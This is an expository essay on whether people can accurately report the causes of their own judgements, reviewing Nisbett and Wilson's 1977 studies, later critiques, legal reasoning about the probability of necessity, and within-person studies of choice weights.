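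Nisbett and Wilson ran another study in which opposite reactions are plausible. They asked 75 male students to predict how much shock they would take in an experiment, and one version of the instructions included a promise that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The phrase did not change the average prediction. Most of the students who had read it said that it had affected them, and more than 80% of these said that it had raised their prediction. If all these reports were correct, the students who lowered their predictions must have done so, on average, by more than four times as much as the others raised theirs. But some people may take "no permanent damage" as a hint of temporary damage, and an alarmed student could easily cut his prediction drastically.

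*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to ordered outcomes such as ratings, where the question is whether a person would have given a different rating without the factor. A researcher cannot calculate this probability of necessity from the means alone, because it requires the share of people in each group who gave each rating, which Nisbett and Wilson do not report.

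They have one study that tests the reports as a set in a different way. In unpublished work by Eugene Borgida, Nisbett and Amos Tversky, 60 students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one "randomly chosen" participant had behaved. This information pulled their guesses strongly towards that participant's behaviour in some cases and had no such effect in others, yet the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree throughout. If their reports had been accurate, they should have reported relying on it more where the pull was stronger. The comparison doesn't show whether any one student's report was accurate, but it also doesn't depend on a single null result.

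### Three of twelve

The theory behind the dummy-pill experiment was that participants took four times as much current because they blamed the pill for the symptoms of the shocks. In interviews that Nisbett and Wilson did not report until 1977, 3 of 12 participants said that they had thought something like this. The other nine may have been unaware of what had influenced them, but the interviews don't prove it.

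But perhaps the pill influenced only the three who said so. If the average current without the pill's supposed side effects is one unit, the twelve people, who averaged four units, took 48 in all. If nine of them were unaffected and took one unit each, the other three must have taken the remaining 39, or 13 each. If six were affected and the other six took one unit each, the affected six would have needed to take seven each.

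Thirteen times the normal amount seems like a lot for anyone to tolerate, so the pill probably affected more than three people. How many more depends on how widely tolerance varies and how much current the apparatus could deliver, and the 1977 paper reports neither. The end points of a rating scale limit how far anyone can move, so a mean shift of three points on a 7-point scale requires at least half of the people to have moved. The individual readings from the shock experiment might show the same thing at a glance.

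The effect wasn't uniform. According to *Interpersonal Simulation of an Attribution Experiment*, participants given the relevant pill instructions tolerated more shock when the experimenters had induced low fear, but not when fear was high. A treatment whose effect depends so much on a person's state could easily work on some members of a group and fail on others.

A person can also be influenced by the pill without having the thought that the theory predicts. The interviewer asked participants whether it had occurred to them that the pill was causing physical effects. Someone who said no may have been right about his thoughts even if he would have stopped sooner without the pill. The three reports therefore can't be the numerator of an awareness ratio, because they count people who remembered a particular line of reasoning, not people who noticed an influence.

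### The same inference in court

Courts face this problem when someone claims that a chemical or a medical product made them ill. *Differential Etiology* explains that the plaintiff must prove both general causation, that the exposure can cause the injury at all, and specific causation, that it caused this plaintiff's injury and that nothing else did. Studies of groups provide evidence about general causation. For specific causation, the usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", or a probability above 50%.

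Some courts connect the two through the relative risk, which is the rate of illness with the exposure divided by the rate without it (p1/p0). The lower limit on the probability of necessity equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so a doubled risk gives a lower limit of 50%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 California ruling that required a doubling of the risk to prove that silicone implants had caused a plaintiff's breast cancer. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists other cases, including one from New York in 2001 in which the court excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence had to show a relative risk above two to be sufficient. Insurers in some countries use the same rule for occupational cancers, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*.

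The average word cue doubled the frequency of its target word, which would just about reach this threshold for a student drawn at random from those who learned the cue and gave the word. The ratio for the right-most stockings is 40 to 25, or 1.6, which is below the threshold.

The formula gives only a minimum, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that the factor probably had no influence. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) makes this point in a commentary on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking. If smokers are 20 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a randomly chosen smoker's lung cancer is at least 95%. If the relative risk is below two, the probability may still be above 50%, but the group data alone can't show whether it is.

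The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long warned against treating the minimum as the probability itself. The attributable fraction, which is the excess share of cases among exposed people, is easy to mistake for the share of cases to which the exposure contributed. Greenland called this confusion "a methodologic error that has become a social problem" in the title of a 1999 article. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the illness come earlier.

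*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a small example. One of two exposed people dies during the study and the other survives. The same happens to their unexposed twins, but the death comes later in the study. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure hastened the death in the exposed group. A word cue could similarly make a student think of "Tide" immediately when they would otherwise have thought of it a few seconds later. Researchers who only counted answers would miss this influence, but they might detect it if they recorded response times.

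Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, propose that courts separate two kinds of expert evidence and use different standards for admitting each. Framework evidence describes what is true in general, such as that benzene can cause cancer. Diagnostic evidence applies general findings to a particular case, for example to determine whether benzene caused a plaintiff's leukaemia. They complain that judges rarely explain why they let an expert go beyond general findings in one case but not another. In these terms, the experiments on word pairs and stockings provide framework evidence about self-reports.

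Broadbent adds that applying a group figure to one person requires assuming that nothing marks that person out as untypical. The reason a person gives may show that they are untypical. Suppose that, among students whose mothers use Tide, 40% name it without the cue and 45% with it. The lower limit on the probability of necessity for these students would be 0.05/0.45, or 11%, even if it is 50% for the students as a whole. So a student who says he named Tide because his mother uses it gives the experimenter a reason to think that the 50% may not apply to him.

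## What did Smith and Miller, White and other critics object, and what was the reply?

Much of the argument after 1977 was about an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. They gave women a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, with a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. They varied five facts from reader to reader. Four were in the file, which might or might not mention that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the experimenters told the reader that she would later meet this applicant or a different one.

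Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant, and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. She then said how the facts she had learned had influenced each rating. Observers, who saw no file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her.

For each rating, Nisbett and Bellows took the average effect of each of the five facts and the average reported influence, and correlated the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Nisbett and Wilson give these results:

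| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' and observers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The observers did about as well as the readers on every rating, and their answers on intelligence correlated .98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Bellows had predicted this pattern. Everyone learns what is supposed to make a person seem intelligent, so both groups should get that rating right. For the other three, the experimenters deliberately included influences that few people would think of. Earlier research had found, for instance, that people rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

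Each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, so one unusual fact could change it greatly. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .14 from five pairs runs from about −.85 to .91. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing because it was high for all four ratings.

### Average reports and individual reports

In a 1978 reply, the social psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the statistics, among other things. Nisbett and Bellows had compared averages with averages and treated the differences between readers as error, but whether a reader knows what influenced her depends on her own rating and her own report.

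Four invented readers show what the averages can hide. Suppose that all of them read about the spilled coffee, and that we somehow know how many points it added to each one's liking for the applicant:

| Reader | Real effect | Report, case 1 | Report, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Beth | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Carol | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dora | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Average | +1 | −1 | +1 |

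In case 1, every report is two points too low, but the reports match the differences between the women exactly. In case 2, all four women give the same stock answer, so the average is exactly right but no report reflects anything particular to the woman who gave it. Case 2 would score better on Nisbett and Bellows's method, and case 1 on a correlation across readers. Neither method measures how many of the women gave a true answer, which is none in case 1 and two (Beth and Carol) in case 2.

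Averages are still good evidence of error. If every reader's report were exactly right, the average report would equal the average effect, however much the readers differed. So if the two averages differ, at least one report is wrong, unless the readers used the reporting scale so differently that their answers cannot sensibly be averaged.

Smith and Miller obtained the original data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. According to *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's (1983) master's thesis on the dispute, the correlations were small but statistically significant, and readers who called a fact influential tended to give ratings above the mean. Smith and Miller saw this as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

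The result counts against the idea that the readers were all reciting one public theory, since the differences between their reports would then have been unrelated to their ratings. But a reader's high rating doesn't show that the coffee affected her. Suppose Anna read about the coffee and gave the applicant a 6, when the average for that version was 5. She may rate everybody a point higher than other people do. Having given a 6, she might reason that the coffee must have made the applicant more endearing. Her report would then agree with her rating even if the coffee had done nothing, and if enough readers reasoned this way, Smith and Miller would have found their correlation even if no reader had detected an influence. Random assignment can't rule this out, because it determines who reads about the coffee but not who later claims to have been influenced by it.

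An observer who knew that Anna had given a 6 could draw the same conclusion. The observers in the original experiment knew nothing about any individual's ratings, so they could not have matched this kind of accuracy. Observers who had seen the ratings would have been a better comparison for the reanalysis.

The psychologist Peter White also objected to the averaging in 1980. MacCoun reports that in White's experiment, scoring people individually revealed some accuracy that averaging hid. However, *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence in White's data that reports were more accurate because people remembered the judgement.

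Nisbett and Wilson did consider individuals. Their 1977 review included an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people went through a second series of painful shocks. Those who had been given a flimsy justification for this learned better and had weaker skin responses than those given a good one, but did not report significantly less pain. In this experiment and one other, individual participants' reports of their state did not correlate with their behavior. Nisbett and Wilson asked other investigators for the same correlation. Three still had their data, and all three correlations were close to zero. These are person-by-person results, but the participants were describing how they felt, not explaining why they had done something.

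Averages can also agree for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the applicant experiment with 96 business students, using three of the facts. Half the students formed an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half memorised as many details as they could. Across the twelve combinations of fact and rating, average reports correlated .25 with average effects in the impression group and .97 in the memorising group.

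Memorising hardly changed the reports, which correlated .85 between the groups, but it did change the effects, which correlated −.02. Students forming an impression marked the applicant down for having had a car accident, while those who had memorised the file thought the accident made her more sensitive to other people's problems. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorisers drew few conclusions as they read, then used common-sense theories both to make their ratings and to explain them. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim that a correct report can come from a causal theory. It also shows that such a report needn't be right by luck, because the same theory may have produced the judgement.

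### A difference the participants never saw

Smith and Miller next objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made it impossible for participants to identify them. A woman who read about the coffee never read the same file without that detail, and even the experimenters couldn't have worked out the detail's effect from her condition alone.

Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, turns this into a recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter deceives people, shows each person one condition, and asks them to identify what was manipulated. When they fail, the experimenter concludes that they don't understand the causes of their own behaviour. The recipe fits the open-ended questions better than the direct ones, which named the manipulated factor.

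In their book *Human Inference* (1980), Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that "life itself has a between design". Students meet a warm Belgian instructor or a cold one, not two who differ only in warmth. MacCoun agrees that this is technically true but thinks the argument proves too much, because by that standard hardly any experiment could hold everything else constant.

The reply is stronger than MacCoun allows. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit has not seen what she would have done if the knit had been worse. If people can't know about a difference they never encountered, they have no better grounds for asserting an influence than for denying one, and they should answer "I don't know" in both cases. That makes participants' confidence hard to excuse, even if the design excuses their ignorance.

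Still, people don't always need a comparison. The man in Nisbett and Wilson's example knows he dislikes the stranger because the stranger punched him, even if they have never met without a punch. If a student had thought "ocean, moon, tide" before naming the detergent, she too could have reported the influence after a single trial. Smith and Miller's objection matters most for influences that work without such a thought, as the position of the stockings probably did.

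The obvious remedy is a within-person design, which shows the same person several versions of the factor. Nisbett and Ross objected that this gives people extra cues. Someone who sees her ratings drop whenever an applicant is clumsy can infer that clumsiness matters to her, just as an onlooker could. So a correct report doesn't prove that she introspected. But if the question is only whether her explanation is true, it doesn't matter whether she introspected or kept track of her ratings.

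A within-person design can also change what it measures. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that some effects exist only because people don't notice them. Shoppers who realised that position was affecting their judgement of quality would presumably try to correct for it, and their reports would then describe a different kind of choice.

In *Strangers to Ourselves*, Wilson (2002) recalls that most shoppers said they chose their stockings for their superior knit, sheerness or elasticity. Only one said that position had probably influenced her, and she was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about order effects. She had chosen the second pair from the left, one of the two pairs that fewer people than expected picked. Like the experimenters, she had reasoned from a general finding to a single choice. She may have been right, if she had a leftward bias of her own, but she could not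 have learned that from her psychology courses or from the other shoppers' choices.

### Whether any result could count against the theory

Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their theory in a form that nobody could refute. Nisbett and Wilson could take a wrong report as evidence that people can't observe their mental processes, and could explain a correct one by saying that the person had applied a causal theory that happened to fit. Smith and Miller worried that researchers might call a cause plausible partly because people had reported it correctly.

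The history of the film experiment illustrates the worry. Wilson recounts that he and Nisbett were struggling to come up with ideas in Nisbett's office one night when they decided that a vacuum cleaner outside had been distracting them without their noticing. They designed the experiment to reproduce this with the noise of a saw, expecting students to enjoy the film less without realising why. Instead, the noise made no difference, but most students blamed it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson counted this opposite error as support for their view.

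The result could have gone against them, though. The students might have said, correctly, that the noise made no difference. Most of those who saw the blurred picture said that the focus made no difference.

Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain some older research in which reports were accurate. In experiments on learning, the experimenter said "uh-huh" or "good" whenever a participant produced, for example, a plural noun, and plural nouns became more frequent. Early investigators thought participants were unaware of the connection. Later ones questioned them at length and insisted that everyone who had learned was aware of it. Nisbett and Wilson answered that almost nothing else was happening in the room, so the connection was easy to guess. They cited a 1969 experiment in which the connection was less obvious because the participant believed he was the experimenter. Even extensive questioning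 revealed no awareness of it.

The applicant experiment is the best answer to the charge, because Nisbett and Bellows said in advance which reports would be accurate. MacCoun thinks the theory is tenable if researchers specify beforehand what they will count as a plausible cause.

The stricter test of awareness is harder to defend, because even when participants do better than observers, Nisbett and Wilson can attribute this to other kinds of private knowledge. They give the example of a man who believes that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back. He may explain his reaction to such a stranger better than an observer could, but on their account this is because he knows his own history. His explanation is equally true whether he relies on that knowledge or observes the process itself, and it is hard to see what result would show that he had observed it.

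The dispute depends on the distinction between the contents of the mind and its processes. Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined a process, and so could always reclassify an accurate report as a report of content. White argued that any process can be divided into smaller ones. An anecdote in the 1977 paper unintentionally illustrates the problem. An acquaintance said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson replied that this was only an intermediate result and that he still didn't know how he had retrieved his uncle's name, a reply they could have given to any step he named.

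By 1980, Nisbett and Ross were asking instead whether a person is aware that a response depended on a stimulus, however many steps lay between the two. This question does not require defining a process, and an experiment that manipulates a factor can address it, at least for a group.

White's 1988 review of the following decade's research, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell*, lists introspective access and the accuracy of causal reports separately in its subtitle. The two differ, since a person may identify a cause correctly by inference rather than introspection, or may observe her thoughts perfectly and still be wrong about which of them mattered.

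Cotton, another critic writing in 1980, worried that researchers would use Nisbett and Wilson's theory to dismiss participants' accounts that contradicted a hypothesis, and so keep the hypothesis even when it was wrong. Smith and Miller suspected that the 1977 paper already served this purpose. Attribution theory, on which Nisbett had worked, holds that people's behaviour depends on what they take to be the causes of their feelings. In several experiments, people had behaved as the theory predicted without reporting the predicted beliefs. These results were a problem for attribution theory unless people couldn't be expected to report such beliefs.

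Wilson made large concessions in *Strangers to Ourselves*. He writes that readers who wonder how he and Nisbett could make "such a sweeping statement" on the basis of the stocking and saw studies are not alone. He also concedes that the distinction between content and process is "not very tenable". In his example, a song on the radio reminds him of dropping his lunch out of a school window and nearly hitting a teacher. The teacher coached wrestling, which makes him think of two professional wrestlers in turn. He can't say whether each thought is a content or the whole chain is a process.

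Wilson replies that the 1977 paper also drew on several large bodies of research, and he cites a well-known experiment as an example. An attractive woman approached men in a park and gave them her phone number. Of the men she approached on a swaying footbridge, 65% later called and asked for a date, compared with 30% of those she approached while they were resting on a bench. Wilson's explanation is that the men on the bridge mistook some of their fear for attraction. But the researchers counted only phone calls, so their result doesn't show how any of the men would have explained his decision to call.

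Wilson replaces the old distinction with one between the conscious self and the adaptive unconscious, his name for the mental processes that guide behaviour outside awareness. People have to infer the causes of responses that the adaptive unconscious produces, but they have privileged access to the causes of those that come from conscious thought. Wilson says the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases".

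He admits that it is very difficult to tell the two kinds apart. Suppose a customer in a fast-food restaurant orders a chicken sandwich after thinking that it would be healthier than a burger. Her thought seems to explain the order, but she may have had it only because she saw an obese person earlier that day. The thought may not even have affected the order, if something unconscious produced both. Smith and Miller's charge of circularity also applies to the new distinction unless researchers can decide which responses were conscious without first checking whether the reports were right.

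### What the questions asked for

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) claims that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence fails when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what answer an experimenter expects. Psychologists sometimes look for such cues by describing an experiment to people who didn't take part and asking how they would respond. If their answers resemble the participants', the participants may have been responding to the cues. Nisbett and Wilson interpreted the same resemblance as a sign of shared causal theories. Adair and Spinner therefore consider the comparison between participants and outside observers confounded.

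The comparison has another weakness when both groups are accurate. A doctor can see on an X-ray that a patient's leg is broken, but that doesn't show that the patient can't feel it. Likewise, readers may have noticed that the credentials made the applicant seem intelligent, while observers guessed that they would. This defence doesn't work for the other three ratings, where both groups made the same mistakes. They probably relied on a shared theory or a shared idea of what the experimenter wanted to hear.

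White complained that Nisbett and Wilson did not always ask the question their analysis assumed. MacCoun adds that people may give the public theory because it takes less effort than searching their memory. If so, their answers would show how they handled the question, but not what they could have remembered if they had tried.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed this point in a 1980 model of verbal reports, which MacCoun summarises. Information that someone has just attended to stays briefly in short-term memory, where the person can express it by thinking aloud. After that it is either lost or stored in long-term memory, and the person has to retrieve it to answer a later question. Reports should therefore be best during the task, and questions asked afterwards need to help people recall particular thoughts. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions came afterwards and gave little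 such help. The man who was asked why he supposed he had taken more shock than average could give a reasonable answer without trying to remember anything.

By this standard, the 1977 studies tested people under poor conditions, and Ericsson and Simon thought that the results fitted their model. If a shopper thinking aloud while she compared the stockings said that one pair felt smooth, we would know that she hadn't made up that reason for the interviewer. But if position influenced her without her thinking about it, she couldn't report its influence, however early we asked.

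MacCoun tested whether thinking aloud makes causal reports more accurate, using 146 students as raters or observers. The raters judged how much they would like 32 fictional people, then reported how much traits such as intelligence and attractiveness had influenced their judgments. Some thought aloud while judging, some were told to attend to how they were judging, and some had no special instructions. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions. The groups typically had only about nine people each, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit.

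### Introspecting a decision without its causes

The most recent criticism, *Telling Just What We Know*, returns to the stockings and argues that sceptics are confused about introspection in two ways. According to the article, they look for knowledge of the psychological causes of the process of deciding, when the proper target is the process itself. They also treat introspecting a decision as if it were the same as reasoning about the decision or looking back on it.

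The first charge has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection requires, at minimum, that introspective knowledge be about the mind. The position of a pair of stockings on a table is not a mental fact, and neither is a crowd's tendency to choose from the right. If a shopper had noticed herself handling each pair, finding the last one smoothest and settling on it, she would have observed her decision correctly, and the statistics on position would not make her observation wrong.

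But the interviewer asked her why she chose that pair. If introspection reveals only that she felt the smoothness and then chose, it doesn't establish that she chose the pair because of the smoothness. The article can defend introspection by limiting what it is supposed to reveal, but then her stated reason needs other support. Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this, since they never denied that people know the contents of their minds.

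It is also doubtful that a process can be separated so neatly from its causes. Finding a pair smooth and then choosing it are only two successive events unless the first helped cause the second. If the process includes that causal connection, someone who introspects on it is observing a cause, and the sceptics were right to examine reports about causes. If it doesn't, "process" means little more than a series of conscious thoughts, which Nisbett and Wilson would have called content.

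The second charge is fair to people who cite the study as proof that introspection itself goes wrong. According to the encyclopedia entry, a restrictive account of introspection would require attention to mental states as they occur. The interviewer spoke to the shoppers only after they had announced a choice. The entry adds that many philosophers think such direct detection is impossible, or absent even from some standard examples of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson, however, did not simply equate reasoning with introspection, but thought that people often mistake one for the other. A shopper who found her reason by reasoning would not have been observing her decision, so she would not have misperceived it, but she could still have given the interviewer a false reason.

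## What do studies of one person over many choices show?

When a shopper picks one pair of stockings, researchers have no other choice of hers to compare it with. If she chose a hundred times, and the knit, colour and position of the stockings varied each time, researchers could work out how much each of these affected her choices. They could then check what she says about herself against her own behaviour instead of a crowd's.

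### From choices to weights

MacCoun's experiment on thinking aloud used a simple version of this method. Each student rated 32 fictional people once each, one for every combination of five two-valued traits: gender, intelligence, attractiveness, extraversion and politics. Sixteen of the people were attractive and sixteen were not, and the two sets were identical in the other four traits. The difference in a student's mean liking between the two sets is the average effect of attractiveness over that one student's judgements, rather than over many people's.

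In many later studies, people choose between options, so researchers have to infer the influence of each attribute by fitting a model. In the standard model, a renter comparing two homes multiplies each attribute of a home, such as its size, by an attribute weight, which is how much that attribute matters to her. She adds up the results and tends to choose the home with the higher total. Researchers use a computer to find the weights that best account for her choices. They then ask her how much each attribute mattered and correlate her answers with the fitted weights.

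Here is an invented renter:

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Quiet street | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Decor | 0.10 | 0 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 |

The correlation across her five attributes is 0.87. She knows what mattered most and what hardly mattered, but she ranks the kitchen and the quiet street in the wrong order and reports the street as two and a half times as important as it was. So even when the correlation is very high, a person can make sizeable mistakes about particular attributes.

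### Early results

White's 1980 experiment, on which MacCoun modelled his own, also asked people how much they would like 32 fictitious people. White scored each participant's reports against that participant's own ratings. Some participants reported on each judgement straight after making it, and others reported a week later. White reasoned that after a week people would have forgotten how they had judged but would still have their general theories about liking. If immediate reports were more accurate, that would suggest people were remembering how they had judged. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate on three of five traits, but the advantage disappeared when White pooled the data across people, possibly because opposite effects on different people cancelled out.

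White's comparison had a weakness of its own. A week also weakens people's memory of the ratings they gave, and they could have inferred from those ratings what mattered to them. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* also questioned the design, and reported a new version with 51 undergraduates. Neither the new experiment nor the reanalysis of White's data supported the idea that remembering the judgement makes reports more accurate.

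In MacCoun's experiment, the correlation between a student's reports and the real influences averaged 0.35. Students who reported a week later were about as accurate as those who reported at once. Observers, who read the same descriptions, saw a student's ratings and listened to a recording of the session, were about as accurate too. But MacCoun's measure was rough because it used only 32 ratings. A trait that made no difference to a student would still, by chance, appear to have a small influence (a correlation of about 0.14 on average), and this noise lowers everybody's accuracy score.

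MacCoun also describes a 1982 study in which Kraut and Lewis warned people in advance that they would have to report on their judgements. The participants' reports correlated 0.42 with the real influences, but only 0.15 after the researchers allowed for what uninvolved observers would have expected.

Wright and Rip got much better results in 1981. According to MacCoun, they described 32 hypothetical colleges to 140 high school juniors and their parents, using five features for each, and asked them to rank the colleges. Everyone then rated how desirable each feature was, based on their own ranking, and guessed the ratings of the other two family members. People's reports about themselves explained 40% more of the variance than their relatives' guesses did. The relatives were a demanding comparison because they had just done the same task and had known the person for years.

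Accuracy varied widely, so Wright and Rip ran a second experiment to find out why. They led some people to rely heavily on features that others tended to ignore, and hinted to half of the participants that some features were more respectable reasons for a choice than others. Those who had relied on the less respectable features gave less accurate reports. Participants told instead to concentrate on accurate recall again did better than observers. Some inaccurate reports may therefore come from people who know what influenced them but would rather not say.

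Two studies of mood suggested the opposite. Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. They estimated from each woman's diary how strongly each factor correlated with her mood, then asked her how much each had affected it. The women's answers differed greatly from the estimates and were almost identical to outsiders' guesses. However, the study did not assign factors such as the weather or the day of the week, so Weiss and Brown were comparing answers about causes with correlations. Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982), in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood*, avoided this mismatch by asking what predicted mood. According to MacCoun, their results were the same.

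MacCoun suspects that two months was too long for people to remember what had affected them. The task also differed from ranking colleges, in which people read the facts and decide what to make of them. People don't choose their moods by weighing facts such as the weather. To know what affects her mood, a woman has to notice a pattern over some sixty days, and an outsider with a good theory of moods may guess that pattern just as well.

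### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested self-knowledge about choices much more thoroughly. They recruited 300 Americans for each of five studies and kept 1,144 of the 1,500 for analysis. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, with a table showing nine attributes of each. Two of these studies used hypothetical homes to rent. The third used real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

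Earlier researchers had generally assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, as in the model above. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. People may go by a single attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or note only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. People can use the third shortcut alone or with either of the other two, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighted sum.

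The method of comparing options can change the choice even when the weights stay the same. Suppose that size has a weight of 0.75 for a renter and the kitchen has a weight of 0.20. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. A renter who adds up the weighted scores gets 0.395 for A and 0.405 for B, and takes B. A renter who notes only which home is better on each feature gives A the full 0.75 for size and B the full 0.20 for its kitchen, and takes A.

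Suppose researchers fit a weighted sum to the choices of the second renter, who keeps turning down far better kitchens for a little more space. The sum can match those choices only with distorted weights, which would probably make the kitchen look less important to her than it is. Her report would then seem wrong when the mistake was in the model. This could have happened often in the older studies, because the full weighted sum best described only 40% of the participants in the new ones.

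Morris and colleagues therefore fitted both the weights and the method to each person's choices. They asked participants to report their weights in several formats and to say how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. In the first study of homes, everyone saw the same pairs, and in the second, each participant saw a new set:

| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
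|---|---|---|---|
| Mean within-person correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who reported the right choice method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The second row shows that the results don't depend on these people. The third row addresses the concern that people knew only which attributes they had ignored. Participants described their method less accurately, although random guessing would have been right only about one time in six.

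The figures for films may be lower partly because the attributes came from viewers' ratings of real films. Good dialogue and a good plot presumably often go together, which makes it hard to estimate separate weights for them in a model, and perhaps hard for a person to tell which one she is responding to.

In the other two studies, each participant was an observer who saw all of one person's choices and tried to infer that person's weights and method. This was a much fairer comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's. The observers were also paid more for greater accuracy, while the people who had made the choices were not. The observers' mean correlations were still lower than the choosers', at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, and the observers identified the right method less often.

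The choosers may have had an advantage even if they did not observe themselves choosing. Someone who already knows she would hate a small home can report a large weight on size from that knowledge alone. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than others, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not describe their own choices more accurately. The researchers concede that these results don't settle the matter.

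Many specialists would not have expected these results. The team described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a within-person correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. But the experts' average guess for the choice method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The choice method, the fit of the model and participants' understanding of the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Nothing else that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted accuracy, including questionnaires on which people rated their own insight.

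Some of the variation is probably noise. A correlation over nine attributes is imprecise, so someone whose true accuracy was 0.57 could easily score between about −0.15 and 0.90. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that a participant lacks self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest testing the same people twice to see whether the differences last.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people generally have no idea why they choose as they do. But the participants were reporting on nine attributes that a table had shown them a hundred times. The shoppers in the stocking study failed to notice the influence of position, which no table listed. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the two options and of the attributes, and did not ask about either order. A participant could have had a strong tendency to pick the option on the right, been unaware of it, and still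 scored 0.9 on the attributes. Morris and colleagues mention that subtle visual cues can influence choices of this kind, and propose testing whether people can report that influence.

### Parents choosing schools

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about self-reports of school choice. Participants made 14 choices, each among three invented high schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate, test results and parents' ratings. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these percentages and the fitted weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.54 across four studies, one of which was limited to parents with a child of about high school age.

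These figures measure something different from the 0.80 for homes, so the two aren't directly comparable. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated a correlation across people for each attribute, which shows, for example, whether people who gave graduation rates more weight than others did also reported giving them more weight. Suppose every parent puts about 40% of the weight on graduation rates and 5% on other parents' opinions, and reports roughly that. Each parent knows what matters to her, but the correlation across parents could be close to zero because they hardly differ.

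Measurement error would keep the correlation below 1 even if people knew their own weights perfectly. To allow for this, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose by exactly the weights that the participants had stated. The simulated correlations averaged 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three studies, well above the human ones. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the simulated people never hesitated or slipped as real people do. Such lapses make the fitted weights less reliable, especially with only 14 choices per person. To compensate for the small number of choices, the fitting method uses the whole sample's choices to improve each parent's estimate, which pulls the fitted weights towards the group's.

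Cash and Oppenheimer also worked out which school each parent would have picked using her stated weights and using her fitted weights. The two predictions differed in 16.41% of the choices in the parents' study, and in up to 20.63% elsewhere. Among three schools, two unrelated ways of picking would differ about two thirds of the time, so the parents' stated weights were a decent guide. Some of the disagreements must have been between schools that were almost equally good by either set of weights. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents are likely to look for the wrong information and end up with worse schools, but choices among invented schools are weak evidence for that.

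Their last study has a result closer to Nisbett and Wilson's. Some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from a fictitious rating website. Depending on the condition, the grade's average fitted weight was between 12% and 17%, but participants put it at only 6% to 12%. Perhaps people don't like to think that they follow ratings, but part of the difference may come from the formula, which defines an attribute's weight as the gap in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these gaps for all attributes. A gap can't be negative, so random error gives some weight even to an attribute that a person ignored.

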